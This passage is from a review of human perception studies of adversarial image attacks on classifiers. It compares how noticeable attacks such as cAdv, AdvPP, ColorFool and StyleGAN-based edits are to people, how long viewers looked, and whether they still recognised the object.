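
To find out whether their results depended on which network was attacked, they tested the altered pictures on four ordinary networks. Pictures that fooled more of these networks were not consistently easier or harder to spot (rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08). But all the pictures had been made to fool the robust network, so the comparison can't show how noticeable an attack on an ordinary network would be.

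The AdvPP paper has better evidence, because its pictures were made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues showed people an original beside its altered version for up to ten seconds and asked which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, people would choose wrongly half the time. They chose wrongly in only 2.6% of cases for Natural Color Fool, 6.7% for ColorFool and 16.9% for cAdv. For AdvPP, the error rate fell from 31.2% to 25.4% as the steering strength rose from 5 to 20. Seeing the original alongside makes an edit easier to find, but colour attacks can be visible even when the target classifier isn't robust.

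### Earlier studies that found the images convincing

In the earlier study of cAdv by Bhattad and colleagues, crowd workers mistook the altered picture for the real one almost half the time. The study had 598 participants, and at least ten of them judged each pair of pictures. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 16.9% is for the same attack, also against an ordinary ResNet-50.

Careless answers can't explain the difference. If attentive workers had chosen cAdv's picture 16.9% of the time, about 92% of all answers would have to be random guesses to produce the 47.3% measured for the standard version of cAdv. With that much guessing, workers would have chosen any altered picture at least 46% of the time, but they chose pictures with enlarged adversarial noise only 33.2% of the time.

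Viewing time is a more likely explanation. The cAdv pairs appeared for three seconds, and the pairs of faces in the SemanticAdv study by Qiu and colleagues appeared for two. The 77 participants in that study also found the milder edits convincing. SCOOTER had no time limit, and its raters spent an average of six to eight seconds on a single picture. People may well miss semantic changes at a glance but notice them when they look longer. However, the studies also used different pictures and questions, and none of them varied viewing time alone.

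*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) included the control that SCOOTER lacks. The attack used StyleGAN, which has separate inputs for style, such as viewpoint, furniture and colours, and for fine random detail. It adjusted one kind of input until a classifier made a mistake. Workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% after changes to fine detail and 70.8% after changes to style. The attack therefore added little that people could notice, although about a quarter of the unaltered pictures looked fake.

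Pictures of this kind can also fool a defended classifier. One with randomised smoothing was right on 63.1% of clean pictures but only 21.7% of those with altered style. An attack can therefore fool a defended classifier without visibly damaging the picture, at least for scenes and objects that a generator draws well.

### Whether people still recognise the object

SCOOTER didn't ask raters what the pictures showed, so its ratings can't show whether an attack preserved the correct label.

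This matters most for ACA. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 98.9% of the original photographs but only 26.6% of ACA's pictures, although these were made to fool a different network. Of the ACA pictures that people rated, more than half fooled all four ordinary networks. But Fazlija and colleagues describe the main object in these pictures as usually abstract. If people could no longer name it, some of the classifiers' answers would not be clear mistakes, and ACA's transfer between networks would be less exceptional than it looks.

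People asked to label the altered images have mostly still recognised the object. Zhang and colleagues had five people classify handwritten digits made by a version of AdvPP that had learned from shifted, rotated and warped copies of each digit. The five named the original digit in 92.6% of cases. The rate is high partly because the researchers had adjusted every attack so that about 90% of its digits would keep their meaning.

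Poursaeed and colleagues asked three workers to label each of 4,800 altered pictures of rooms, outdoor scenes, cars and cats. The majority answer matched the intended label for 99.7% of pictures with altered detail and 98.7% of those with altered style. A few style changes made the picture unrecognisable or led workers to choose the wrong label.
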